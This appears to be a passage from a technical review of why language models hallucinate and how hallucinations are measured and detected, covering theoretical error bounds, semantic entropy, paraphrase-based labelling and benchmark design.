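Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to prompts and to any set of responses an evaluator counts as errors. They compare generating an answer with the seemingly easier task of deciding whether a given response is valid. They prove that a model will generate errors if its probabilities can't be used to tell valid responses from invalid ones.

In the classification test, half the responses are valid ones drawn from the source, which is again free of errors, and half are drawn uniformly from the errors for a prompt. Let a be the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and b the smallest number of erroneous ones. The model serves as a classifier that accepts a response if its probability exceeds 1/b and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is

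error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − a/b − m.

Here m compares only the total probability of all accepted responses under the model with their total probability under the source.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately:

1. **Accepted errors.** The model gives each of these a probability above 1/b for its prompt, while the test gives it at most 1/(2b). The model therefore generates accepted errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
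2. **Rejected valid responses.** The source produces these twice as often as they appear in the test. The model gives rejected responses the same total probability as the source does, to within m. Valid responses can account for at most a/b of that total, because each prompt has at most a of them and each has a probability of at most 1/b. The rest must be on errors.

Adding the two parts gives the theorem. To check it, take the earlier model that guesses birthdays evenly among 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, so the classifier rejects everything and is wrong half the time. The valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", so a/b is 2/364. Both totals in m are zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 0.995, and the model's actual error rate is 0.997.

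Kalai and colleagues also explain why m should be small after pretraining. They consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted responses by the same factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. The derivative of the training loss with respect to that factor, at a factor of 1, has magnitude m. If m were not zero, a small adjustment would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make the adjustment should learn it. Requiring m to be small is weaker than requiring ordinary calibration because it concerns a single threshold. A developer can test it by comparing the share of training samples above the threshold with the share of the model's own samples above it.

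Misclassification can also result from a poor model. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so when it completes the earlier prompts ending in "completely out of", it cannot use the first word, "She" or "He". If the two prompts are equally common and "her mind" and "his mind" are the only endings, the model is wrong at least half the time.

In the supplement to their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues derive this from a theorem about questions with exactly one valid response among C choices. For at least one threshold, the model's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the classifier's misclassification rate, with no correction for miscalibration. The proof uses a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1, so that the classifier accepts each response with the probability the model gives it.

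A better model can avoid errors of this kind. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

### Facts that occur once

No model can remove errors about arbitrary facts that it has never seen. For these, Kalai and colleagues assume that each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other prompts. The source sometimes gives this answer and sometimes "I don't know". The singleton rate s is the number of prompts that receive a definite answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. With probability at least 99 per cent,

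error rate ≥ s − 2/b − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − m.

The main step of the proof uses the fact that training reveals nothing about the answers to unseen prompts, so those answers can be treated as if they were picked after training. Whatever the model has learned, its classifier will then be wrong on those prompts half the time on average. Doubling the resulting error, as the earlier theorem allows, gives the missing mass, which s estimates.

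If 20 per cent of the training examples are singletons and each birthday has 364 wrong dates, the bound is as follows.

| Training examples | 2/b | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate, before subtracting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.329 | No guarantee |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.19 |

The values in the last column rise because the proof has to allow for an unlucky sample, and that allowance shrinks as the data grow. The rise doesn't mean that models hallucinate more as they see more data.

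Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to the bound. It memorizes every answer it has seen. For an unseen prompt, it says "I don't know" as often as the source would and otherwise names a date at random. With 99 per cent probability, its error rate is at most 0.21 for a million examples and 0.20 for a billion. The 2026 supplement shows that this model satisfies the calibration condition at every threshold, not just at 1/b. A model can therefore meet even this stricter condition with an error rate not much above the singleton rate.

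The theorem also implies that, with a billion examples, a model that never errs in this setting must have an m of at least 0.19. Such models exist, since a program could look up answers in a database and say "I don't know" to every other question. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which pretraining produces.

The singleton rate for real facts is hard to estimate. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers try to remove duplicates from their training text, and that in many natural collections a constant share of items occurs only once, however large the collection grows. They suggest that public meeting notes might contain facts that appear only once. An evaluator cannot count these facts without access to the training data, and even with access would have to recognize different wordings of the same fact.

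### An ideal predictor with an ambiguous context

The posterior definition leads to a similar conclusion without any assumption about calibration. Take a model whose answers follow the posterior predictive exactly, so that it in effect draws a mechanism g from the posterior and answers as g would. The real mechanism f is, as far as anyone can tell from the context, another independent draw from the same posterior. The posterior hallucination rate is therefore

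PHR(x) = Σ_f Σ_g p(f | D) × p(g | D) × P(Y ∉ S(f, x) | x, g).

Every term is zero or positive, so the rate is positive whenever two mechanisms remain possible and one of them sometimes gives answers outside the other's likely set. For example, the guessed birthday has a PHR of 0.997 even though the model has made the best possible use of its context.

Choosing answers more carefully would only partly help. A model that always named the same date would be wrong just as often. An answer carries no risk only if it is in the likely set of every mechanism that remains possible. Ambiguity that doesn't affect the question does no harm.

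Kalai and Vempala's proof has the same structure. They fix the training data and then draw the source from its posterior. The training data correspond to the context, the source to the mechanism, and the source's support to the likely set. An ideal Bayesian predictor in their setting averages over the possible sources, so its innovation rate equals the expected missing mass. By Das and Srivastava's argument, almost all of that probability falls on hallucinations.

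The two definitions differ more in how hallucinations can be reduced. If the mechanism is a labelling scheme, the user can add examples to the prompt until only one scheme fits, and the posterior hallucination rate (PHR) then falls to ε or less. But if the model doesn't know someone's birthday, adding examples of other people's birthdays won't supply it.

### Averages that no cause would produce

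Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?*, also study ideal estimators, but their definition of hallucination is harder to satisfy. They assume that an answer has one of several hidden causes. For example, a request for a picture of an animal might lead to a cat or a dog. They count an estimate as a hallucination if its probability, or its density for continuous answers, is at most some threshold θ under every cause.

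Jesson and colleagues' definition compares an answer only with the real mechanism, so an answer that fits only a different mechanism is a hallucination. Under Liu, Hu and colleagues' definition, it is not. If we treat the two mechanisms in the earlier example with answers A and B as the hidden causes, each answer is very likely under one of them, so neither is a hallucination under this second definition, even though the PHR is 0.423.

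An estimator that minimizes expected squared error can still hallucinate in this sense because it gives the average of the possible answers. Suppose there are two equally likely causes, one producing answers around −3 and the other around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The average, 0, has an expected squared error of 10, compared with 19 for an answer of 3. But the density under each cause is 0.40 at its centre and only 0.004 at 0, so with θ = 0.01 the best estimate is a hallucination.

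Liu, Hu and colleagues prove that there are infinitely many such cases. They extend the result to near-optimal estimators, and to inputs that contain a hint about the cause, provided the estimator's output changes only gradually with its input. They also derive a lower bound on how often hallucinations occur, which they acknowledge is loose.

This explanation doesn't transfer easily to language models, which generate samples instead of averages. In the example, a random draw from the true distribution would be a hallucination less than 1 per cent of the time. Liu, Hu and colleagues argue that their results also hold for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, which is lowest when the model matches the true distribution. But their proof treats the whole list of probabilities as the estimate. If one cause always produces "cat" and the other always produces "dog", the ideal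 model gives each word 50 per cent, which matches neither cause's probabilities. The user sees only the sampled word, and either word is plausible.

Their three experiments provide limited support:

- **Coins.** A small transformer learned to predict how many heads a set of coins would give from the coins' labels. Its training loss fell without a corresponding change in how probable its estimates were for those coins. However, the number of heads from a given set of coins has a single peak, so the experiment doesn't test averaging between peaks.
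- **Text.** The researchers trained two Qwen models further on 300 open-ended questions with two answers each. They then measured how closely the models' answers matched common wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. After four rounds of training, similarity had risen from about 0.20 to 0.25 for the smaller model and from 0.19 to 0.21 or 0.22 for the larger. The measure compares strings of characters, so a change in style could account for some of the rise.
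- **Images.** They trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on photographs of cats and dogs. For each animal they marked out a region containing 90 per cent of the real photographs held back for testing, and they counted a generated image as a hallucination if it fell outside both regions. The rate fluctuated while the loss fell. But about 10 per cent of real photographs fall outside their own animal's region, so even a perfect generator could have a rate well above zero.

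Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Sumukh Aithal and colleagues (2024), cited by Liu, Hu and colleagues, attribute hallucinations in such models to blending between nearby clusters, which produces samples in regions the training data don't support. So a model that samples can also produce answers between the peaks of a distribution if it has learned that distribution imperfectly.

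One could define these hallucinations as samples in regions where real data have a low density. This is like a support definition with a threshold above zero. It differs from the definition of Liu, Hu and colleagues when a cause is rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 comes from a third cluster, centred on 20. The overall density at 20 is about 0.0004, a tenth of the density at 0. Any threshold that classifies the implausible average as a hallucination therefore does the same to every answer in the rare cluster, even though an answer of 20 is entirely plausible given its own cause.

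### Infinitely many failures, almost never met

Other results concern what any computer program can do. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues proved a somewhat stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They gave each input a set of acceptable answers, counted any other answer as a hallucination, and showed that these sets can be chosen so that every possible program hallucinates on infinitely many inputs.

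A diagonal argument proves this. Every program is a finite string, so we can list all programs in order. For the first input, we rule out whatever the first program answers. For the second, we rule out the answers of the first two programs, and so on. We rule out only finitely many answers for each input, so acceptable ones always remain. So the tenth program, for example, fails on the tenth input and on every later one.

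The acceptable answers in this proof are chosen only to make the programs fail, and they needn't resemble anything a user would want to know. The proof also doesn't establish how often users would send the inputs on which a model fails. Suppose a user sends the first input with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The infinitely many inputs after the twentieth then have a total probability of about one in a million.

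Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, for any choice of acceptable answers and any distribution of inputs. The proof uses a program that memorizes the answers in its training data and returns an empty string for any other input. One can choose a length that inputs rarely exceed. Only finitely many inputs are within that length, so enough training data will cover nearly all of their probability.

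This requires an enormous amount of training data, all of it with acceptable answers. Their formula gives more than 10³⁰ examples for questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space. They also show that no algorithm could do much better in the worst case without further assumptions about language. Their theorem is meant to show that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the causes are the data and the algorithm, not the limits of computation. It does not guarantee that hallucinations will become rare in practice.

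The theorem is also consistent with the singleton bound. As the data grow without limit, the missing mass shrinks towards zero, and so does the error rate that the bound guarantees.

### Errors from limited memory

A program that memorizes its training data needs enough memory to hold it, and so does a model that avoids hallucination by never innovating, since it must recognize exactly which statements it has seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study what happens when memory is limited. They avoid the problem of missing mass by counting every statement outside the known facts as a non-fact, even if it happens to be true. The model must give each plausible statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be one of the facts.

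They assume that the facts follow no pattern and are a tiny share of all plausible statements. In that case, the number of bits the model must store per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between its scores for facts and its scores for non-facts. If the score is judged by its logarithmic loss, there is only one optimal strategy. The model gives every fact the same high score, gives that score to a share h of the non-facts as well, and gives all other non-facts a score of zero. The share depends only on memory:

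bits stored per fact = log₂(1/h).

With 10 bits per fact, one non-fact in 1,024 looks exactly like a fact, so a trillion non-facts would produce about a billion mistakes. Bringing the expected number below one takes about 40 bits per fact. The model can't avoid these mistakes by accepting only high scores, because a threshold that excludes them also excludes every fact.

Forgetting some facts saves memory but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model must accept or reject each statement and wrongly accepts one non-fact in 1,000. By Guo and Li's formula, it needs about 10 bits per fact to recognize all the facts and about 4 to recognize half. As the number of plausible statements grows without limit, a model with finite memory can avoid false acceptances only by rejecting everything.

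Guo and Li tested this by training small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models scored some non-facts as high as facts, and for given losses the divergence between the scores of facts and non-facts was about 12 per cent above the theoretical minimum. They also trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen on 10,000 random identification numbers or real book numbers, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Here the divergence was 14 to 22 per cent above the minimum, and knowledge from pretraining did not measurably change the trade-off.

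The theory fits these experiments well, but the experiments are designed to make memory scarce. Nobody has measured how much memory a leading model devotes to birthdays or book numbers, and Guo and Li argue that the effective amount can be far smaller than the parameter count suggests. The limit also concerns how a model judges statements it is given, and a model may never generate most of the non-facts it would accept. A system that looks facts up in an external database avoids the limit because it doesn't have to store them in its parameters.

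## Detecting hallucination from repeated samples and rephrased questions

If no reliable source is available to check whether a particular answer is false, a program can sample more answers to the same question and measure how much they differ. This method uses the spread of the model's conditional distribution to predict whether a single output is false. The prediction fails when the distribution is concentrated on a false answer, as with popular misconceptions, or spread across many good answers, as with questions about the regions of Italy.

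### Answer entropy

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, started from the hypothesis that hallucinations are diverse. A model that knows an answer should give much the same response every time, while one that doesn't should give many different responses. They sampled 200 answers to each question at temperature 1 and estimated the entropy of the answers,

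H(A | Q) = the average of −log p(A | Q) over sampled answers A.

The entropy is zero if one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more answers.

On trivia questions, a model with 52 billion parameters had lower entropy on average when it answered correctly. But on programming problems, entropy became a worse predictor as models grew. The larger models solved harder problems, but often with a varied set of correct programs. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that answer entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer, especially for larger models.

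The researchers also showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". This probability often separated right from wrong answers better when the model had first seen several of its other samples.

### Semantic entropy

Some of the variety in a model's answers is only variety of wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different token sequences, so they add to the entropy even though they mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore calculate entropy over meanings:

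1. **Sample.** The program draws several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
2. **Group.** A language model judges whether one answer implies another, given the question. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other.
3. **Calculate.** The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c and rescales the totals to sum to one. The semantic entropy is then −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

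If the answers' probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version uses the share of samples in each group instead. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats,

about the same as for 2.8 equally likely meanings. If all ten answers had different wordings, a count of exact strings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether they had one meaning or ten.

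Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the entropy. The discrete version cannot exceed 2.30 nats, although a model that guesses evenly among 365 birthdays has an entropy of 5.90. This matters little for detection, which only requires separating high values from low ones. Errors at the low end matter more, because a model that gives 90 per cent of its probability to one answer will produce ten matching answers, and so a score of zero, 35 per cent of the time. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the number of samples needed by computing a Bayesian estimate of the entropy.

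Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, so a wrong answer scored higher than a right one about 79 per cent of the time. Entropy over exact wording averaged 0.691, and a method that asks the model whether its answer is true averaged 0.698.

A long text needs more preparation, because a regenerated sentence may turn to another subject, such as a person's family instead of their profession. For biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4, the researchers had a program extract 150 factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and each claim's score was the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. These scores detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether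 each claim was likely to be true. Each score applies to a single claim, although it comes from the model's distributions of answers to questions that no user asked.

Grouping can also separate compatible answers. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". Both were correct, but the program put them in different groups and predicted a hallucination. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s", which implies "in the early 20th century" but is not implied by it, and proposes using the logical relations between answers. Long answers are hard to group because hardly any two match in full. If every sample has its own group, the discrete score is the same for every question, so *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) also measures how similar the groups are.

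### Variety without ignorance

Semantic entropy is computed after grouping sampled answers by meaning, so differences in wording don't raise it, but differences between correct answers still do. If a model asked to name a region of Italy spreads its answers evenly over all 20, its semantic entropy is as high as when it guesses evenly among 20 possible birthdays for a person, even though every region is a correct answer.

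*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports this effect for Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model. Correct responses had higher uncertainty scores when questions had several valid answers, so their scores overlapped more with those of incorrect responses. Underspecified questions had the opposite effect, because the model often picked one interpretation arbitrarily and kept to it across samples. For example, if someone asks about phones and means landlines, ten samples might all give the same answer about mobile phones, and the semantic entropy would be zero.

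*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that existing uncertainty measures work well on unambiguous questions but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones. Researchers usually test these measures on unambiguous questions, so published scores probably overstate how well the measures work in ordinary use.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes it as aleatoric, while *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* discusses it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Semantic entropy contains both under the definitions that Jesson and colleagues use, because it covers all the variation in meaning among a model's answers.

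The labels also depend on what one holds fixed. Jesson and colleagues treat the entropy that remains once the mechanism is known as aleatoric. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an approach that instead fixes the interpretation of the question and treats the remaining entropy as epistemic. Once it is clear, for example, that the user means landlines, any remaining doubt comes from what the model doesn't know about them. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the general point that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the setting.

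### Feeding answers back into the prompt

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting, a way to isolate epistemic uncertainty. Sharma and David describe the method and adapt it to computer programs in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025).

A program samples several answers, adds one of them to the prompt and asks the question again. If the model's answers vary because several are right, the added answer should make little difference. If they vary because the model doesn't know, the added answer should influence the next one. After grouping answers by meaning, the program estimates the probability μ(i, t) that the first answer is in group i and the second in group t. The score is the mutual information between the two,

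I = Σ μ(i, t) ln [μ(i, t) / (μ₁(i) × μ₂(t))],

where μ₁(i) is the overall probability of i as the first answer and μ₂(t) that of t as the second. The score is zero if the second answer doesn't depend on the first.

In the earlier example with answers A and B, the model gave A a probability of 0.692 both when it was uncertain about the mechanism and when it was certain of a mechanism that gave varying answers. The semantic entropy is 0.62 nats in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

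| | Unsure of the mechanism | Sure of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A after an A in the prompt | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Probability of B after a B in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Mutual information | 0.46 nats | 0 |
| Posterior hallucination rate (PHR) | 0.423 | 0 |

Like the PHR, mutual information separates the two cases by checking whether the model's own output changes its later predictions.

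The figures assume that the model treats an earlier answer as an ideal Bayesian predictor would. A real model might copy an answer just because it is in the prompt, which would look like ignorance. Avoiding repetition distorts the score less. If a model chose evenly among Italy's 20 regions but never repeated the one in the prompt, the mutual information would be only ln(20/19), or 0.05 nats. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, the score is zero.

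Sharma and David tested both kinds of score on programming problems. They grouped programs by behaviour, using a tool that looks for inputs on which two programs differ. For GPT-3.5 on easy problems, their entropy score had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests passed, compared with −0.22 for mutual information. They suggest that mutual information has little advantage here because the problems are unambiguous.

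Their calculations may also partly explain the result. In one worked example, three programs fall into three groups, so the mutual information cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats, but they calculate 2.18. Their entropy formula also sums the logarithms without weighting them by probability. For programs with probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, it gives a score of 7.4, although the entropy is below 0.01 nats. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about iterative prompting itself.

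### When every sample contains the same error

If five samples give the same wrong answer, their semantic entropy is zero. *Semantic Energy* uses this case to argue that entropy alone is not enough. Farquhar and colleagues had already excluded such errors, including misconceptions learned from training data and systematic reasoning failures, from what they aimed to detect. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) extends the criticism to most current methods, arguing that they measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, not whether they are correct.

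To detect these high-certainty errors, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the model. *Uncovering Confident Failures* (2025) compares several models of similar size. If each model answers consistently but the models disagree with one another, some of them are probably wrong. However, this comparison wouldn't reveal a misconception that all the models had learned from similar text.

The network's internal state may also help detect hallucination. In an example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, the sampled answers to a maths question agree on a wrong result, but the internal state resembles states associated with uncertainty. *The DECK Taxonomy* (2026) sorts hallucinations into four types by whether samples agree and whether token probabilities are high. Its experiments with three models and four datasets support using a different combination of detectors for each type.

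One of the strongest recent results needs no additional samples. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, calculate the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each step of a single response. They compare these values with token entropies from responses that were not hallucinations. Let F₀(h) be the share of those reference entropies that are at most h. The Calibrated Entropy Score is

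CES = √(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(highest entropy)).

If a response's mean entropy is higher than 70 per cent of the reference values and its highest entropy is higher than 99 per cent of them, its score is √(0.7 × 0.99), or about 0.83. Including the highest entropy should help with a sentence such as "Kalai was born on 15 June", in which only the date is in doubt.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, on eight sets of questions. They found no statistically significant difference in performance between the single-response score and methods that need at least five responses. Much of the advantage of repeated sampling over older single-response measures may therefore come from how those measures summarized the token probabilities.

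An evaluator can use any definition of hallucination to select the reference responses, but the score won't detect hallucinations equally well under every definition. If a model assigns nearly all its probability to a misconception, its token entropies will be low when it repeats the misconception, so the score will be low even if the evaluator counts the misconception as a hallucination.

### Rephrasing the question

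All these methods keep the user's original wording. Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the wording changes. They first examined how other researchers use the term "hallucination" by auditing 91 papers on text models from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with the word in the title.

| Definition of hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
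| Any factual error | 40% |
| Output unfaithful to a source | 21% |
| Output that is logically inconsistent | 4% |

Only 23 per cent treated detecting hallucination as distinct from estimating uncertainty. The audit has no category for posterior definitions, so it can't show how common they are. It lists the paper by Jesson and colleagues under confident errors, although their definition requires neither confidence nor falsehood.

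Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. Asked which distinctions matter most, with several choices allowed, 19 chose whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it. The sample is small, but 15 per cent of the audited papers concluded that models needed external knowledge, and most of those papers had not checked whether rephrasing the question would remove the error.

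The proposed test makes that check. It starts with a question that a model fails to answer correctly and tries equivalent paraphrases, different instructions and different decoding settings, without adding hints. The results determine the label:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version produces the right answer. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark, although they know that it was Noah.
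- **Confabulation:** every version produces a wrong answer with no expression of doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version produces the right answer, and at least one produces an expression of doubt.

Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. They applied the test to short factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. With ten paraphrases per question, the failed questions divided as follows.

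| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

In more than 60 per cent of the failures, the model answered at least one version of the question correctly. Most of the persistent errors changed category when a single instruction allowed the model to say it didn't know.

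The labels were fairly stable. Those based on about ten paraphrases agreed with those based on 30 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Decoding settings affected the labels less than the wording, with Llama's labels agreeing across settings 85 per cent of the time even though its responses were identical only 34 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding. They treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, since another paraphrase might produce the right answer.

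But a single right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma was right on 17 per cent of paraphrases and Llama on 13 per cent. A model guessing evenly among seven plausible answers would do about as well, and in ten independent attempts it would be right at least once 79 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not, on the whole, make the right answer more likely. This is good evidence that the paraphrases didn't hint at the answer, but the model could still have guessed it. Requiring several right answers would make the test stricter.

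### One prompt is one view of the model

Even a perfect measurement of the model's conditional distribution for one prompt can mislead us about what the model can answer. Suppose one wording of the question about Australia's capital gives Sydney a probability of 95 per cent and Canberra 5 per cent, and an equivalent wording reverses these figures. The semantic entropy is only 0.20 nats for each wording, but 0.69 nats for pooled samples drawn equally from both. The additional 0.49 nats is the mutual information between wording and answer.

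A detector that samples answers to only one wording of a question can give a wrong answer a low hallucination score, even if the model usually answers correctly when the question is rephrased. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing as an extension of their method. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) treats the effect of prompt templates as reducible uncertainty, because a better template can remove some of it without changing the model.

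The formulas for hallucination rates have the same limitation. The PHR is defined for one prompt, so a paraphrase can have a different PHR. Kalai and colleagues' error rate averages over prompts, but it treats each paraphrase as a separate prompt with its own frequency. To define a model's hallucination rate on a question, an evaluator has to choose a set of wordings and a weight for each.

### What 14 methods detect

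Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each method only the original questions. The table gives average results for the methods that estimate uncertainty.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer-only instructions** | | | |
| Average hallucination score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
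| Missed by the detector | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Corrected after detection | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| **With "I don't know" allowed** | | | |
| Average hallucination score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed by the detector | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected after detection | 2% | 30% | 0% |

The detectors flagged answers that expressed uncertainty more readily than either kind of hallucination. Kim and colleagues regard this as a failure, because an answer that expresses doubt is not a hallucination by their definition. They warn that a detector could seem to work mainly because it flags these answers.

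However, the label is based on responses to every version of a question, while the detector uses only one version, so the label doesn't always fit the response that a user sees. For example, a model might give a confident wrong date in reply to the original question and express doubt only when another instruction allows it. The label would then be "expressed uncertainty", even though the user needed the original answer to be flagged. Conversely, under the formal definition, "I don't know" in reply to the original question counts as a semantic illusion if any paraphrase produces the right answer.

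The detectors' miss rates also varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. The correction results are clearer. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they detected but hardly any confabulations. Methods that supplied external knowledge corrected only about 20 per cent of confabulations, perhaps because the added material often did not contain the missing fact.

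The most useful signal depended on the type of error. Methods that relied on expressions of doubt were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations. Among the uncertainty methods, those that used the network's internal states detected confabulations best, while those that compared the meanings of several samples corrected the most semantic illusions.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

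Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, because it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines which tokens a program draws. Their example is a model that sometimes names the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues instead use the word for an error that persists however the question is asked. The table assumes that the original answer was wrong and that the model never expresses doubt.

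| Pattern of answers | Arbitrary error (Farquhar's sense) | Persistent error (Kim's sense) |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong depending on the seed | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong birthday each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same misconception in every sample and wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always wrong in one wording, right in another | Not detected by varying only the seed | Semantic illusion |

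The older sense is still in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes confabulations as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers. *The DECK Taxonomy* applies the word to one of its four combinations of sample agreement and token confidence. A detector that finds most confabulations in Farquhar's sense could miss many in Kim's, because semantic entropy is zero for a misconception that appears in every sample.

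## What a benchmark must record and how it should score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmark scores to compare models and decide which changes to keep, so the scoring rule can influence how readily later models guess. What a benchmark has to record depends on the definition of hallucination it is meant to measure.

### What each definition requires

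| | Rate of false answers | Spread of answers to each question | Posterior definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | One correct answer per question | Every acceptable answer | The responses that the mechanism makes likely |
| Answers per question | One | Many | Many, plus further examples of the task |
| Wordings per question | One | Several | One, since each prompt has its own rate |
| Decoding settings | Reported | Fixed and reported | Fixed and reported |
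| Main obstacle | Errors in the reference or the grading | Cost | Nobody observes the mechanism |

One graded answer per question is enough for an average, because chance variation largely cancels out over thousands of questions. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the company Artificial Analysis's test of 6,000 questions on subjects from law to software engineering. They repeated it ten times on a sample of models and found that the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, so they publish results from a single pass.

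A stable average doesn't imply stable answers. Suppose a benchmark has 6,000 questions and scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1. If a model's answers to 900 of the questions (15 per cent) are each independently as likely to be right as wrong, and the rest never change, the standard deviation of the average is √(0.15/6,000), or 0.005. The variation that Jackson and colleagues observed is at least that large, so 900 of the answers could be completely unstable.

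Drawing two answers per question would show whether a model's errors are concentrated on certain questions or spread across all of them. A model that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest has the same 50 per cent error rate as a model with an even chance of being right on every question. But the first model's two grades for a question always match, while the second's match only half the time. Measuring the error rate for a single question takes far more draws, up to about 100 for a margin of 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence.

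A benchmark with only one wording per question cannot detect whether a model's answers are consistent across wordings, even if it draws repeated answers. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) argues that evaluations check correctness but often overlook consistency, and it introduces a measure of consistency called prompt multiplicity. It reports inconsistency of more than 50 per cent on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical test.

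Acceptable answers are easiest to specify when there is only one. Jackson and colleagues had a program revise or discard ambiguous questions. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Removing ambiguity also removes most aleatoric variety, so if a model's answers to such a question differ in meaning, the model probably lacks the knowledge. Other tasks, such as programming, need a procedure for recognizing good answers, because nobody could list every correct program.

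The evaluator must also know which system produced the answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's servers passed requests flagged for safety to older Claude models. Across a wider set of tests, these older models produced about 4 per cent of the output. The measured distribution therefore came from a combination of models, which is also what a customer would use.

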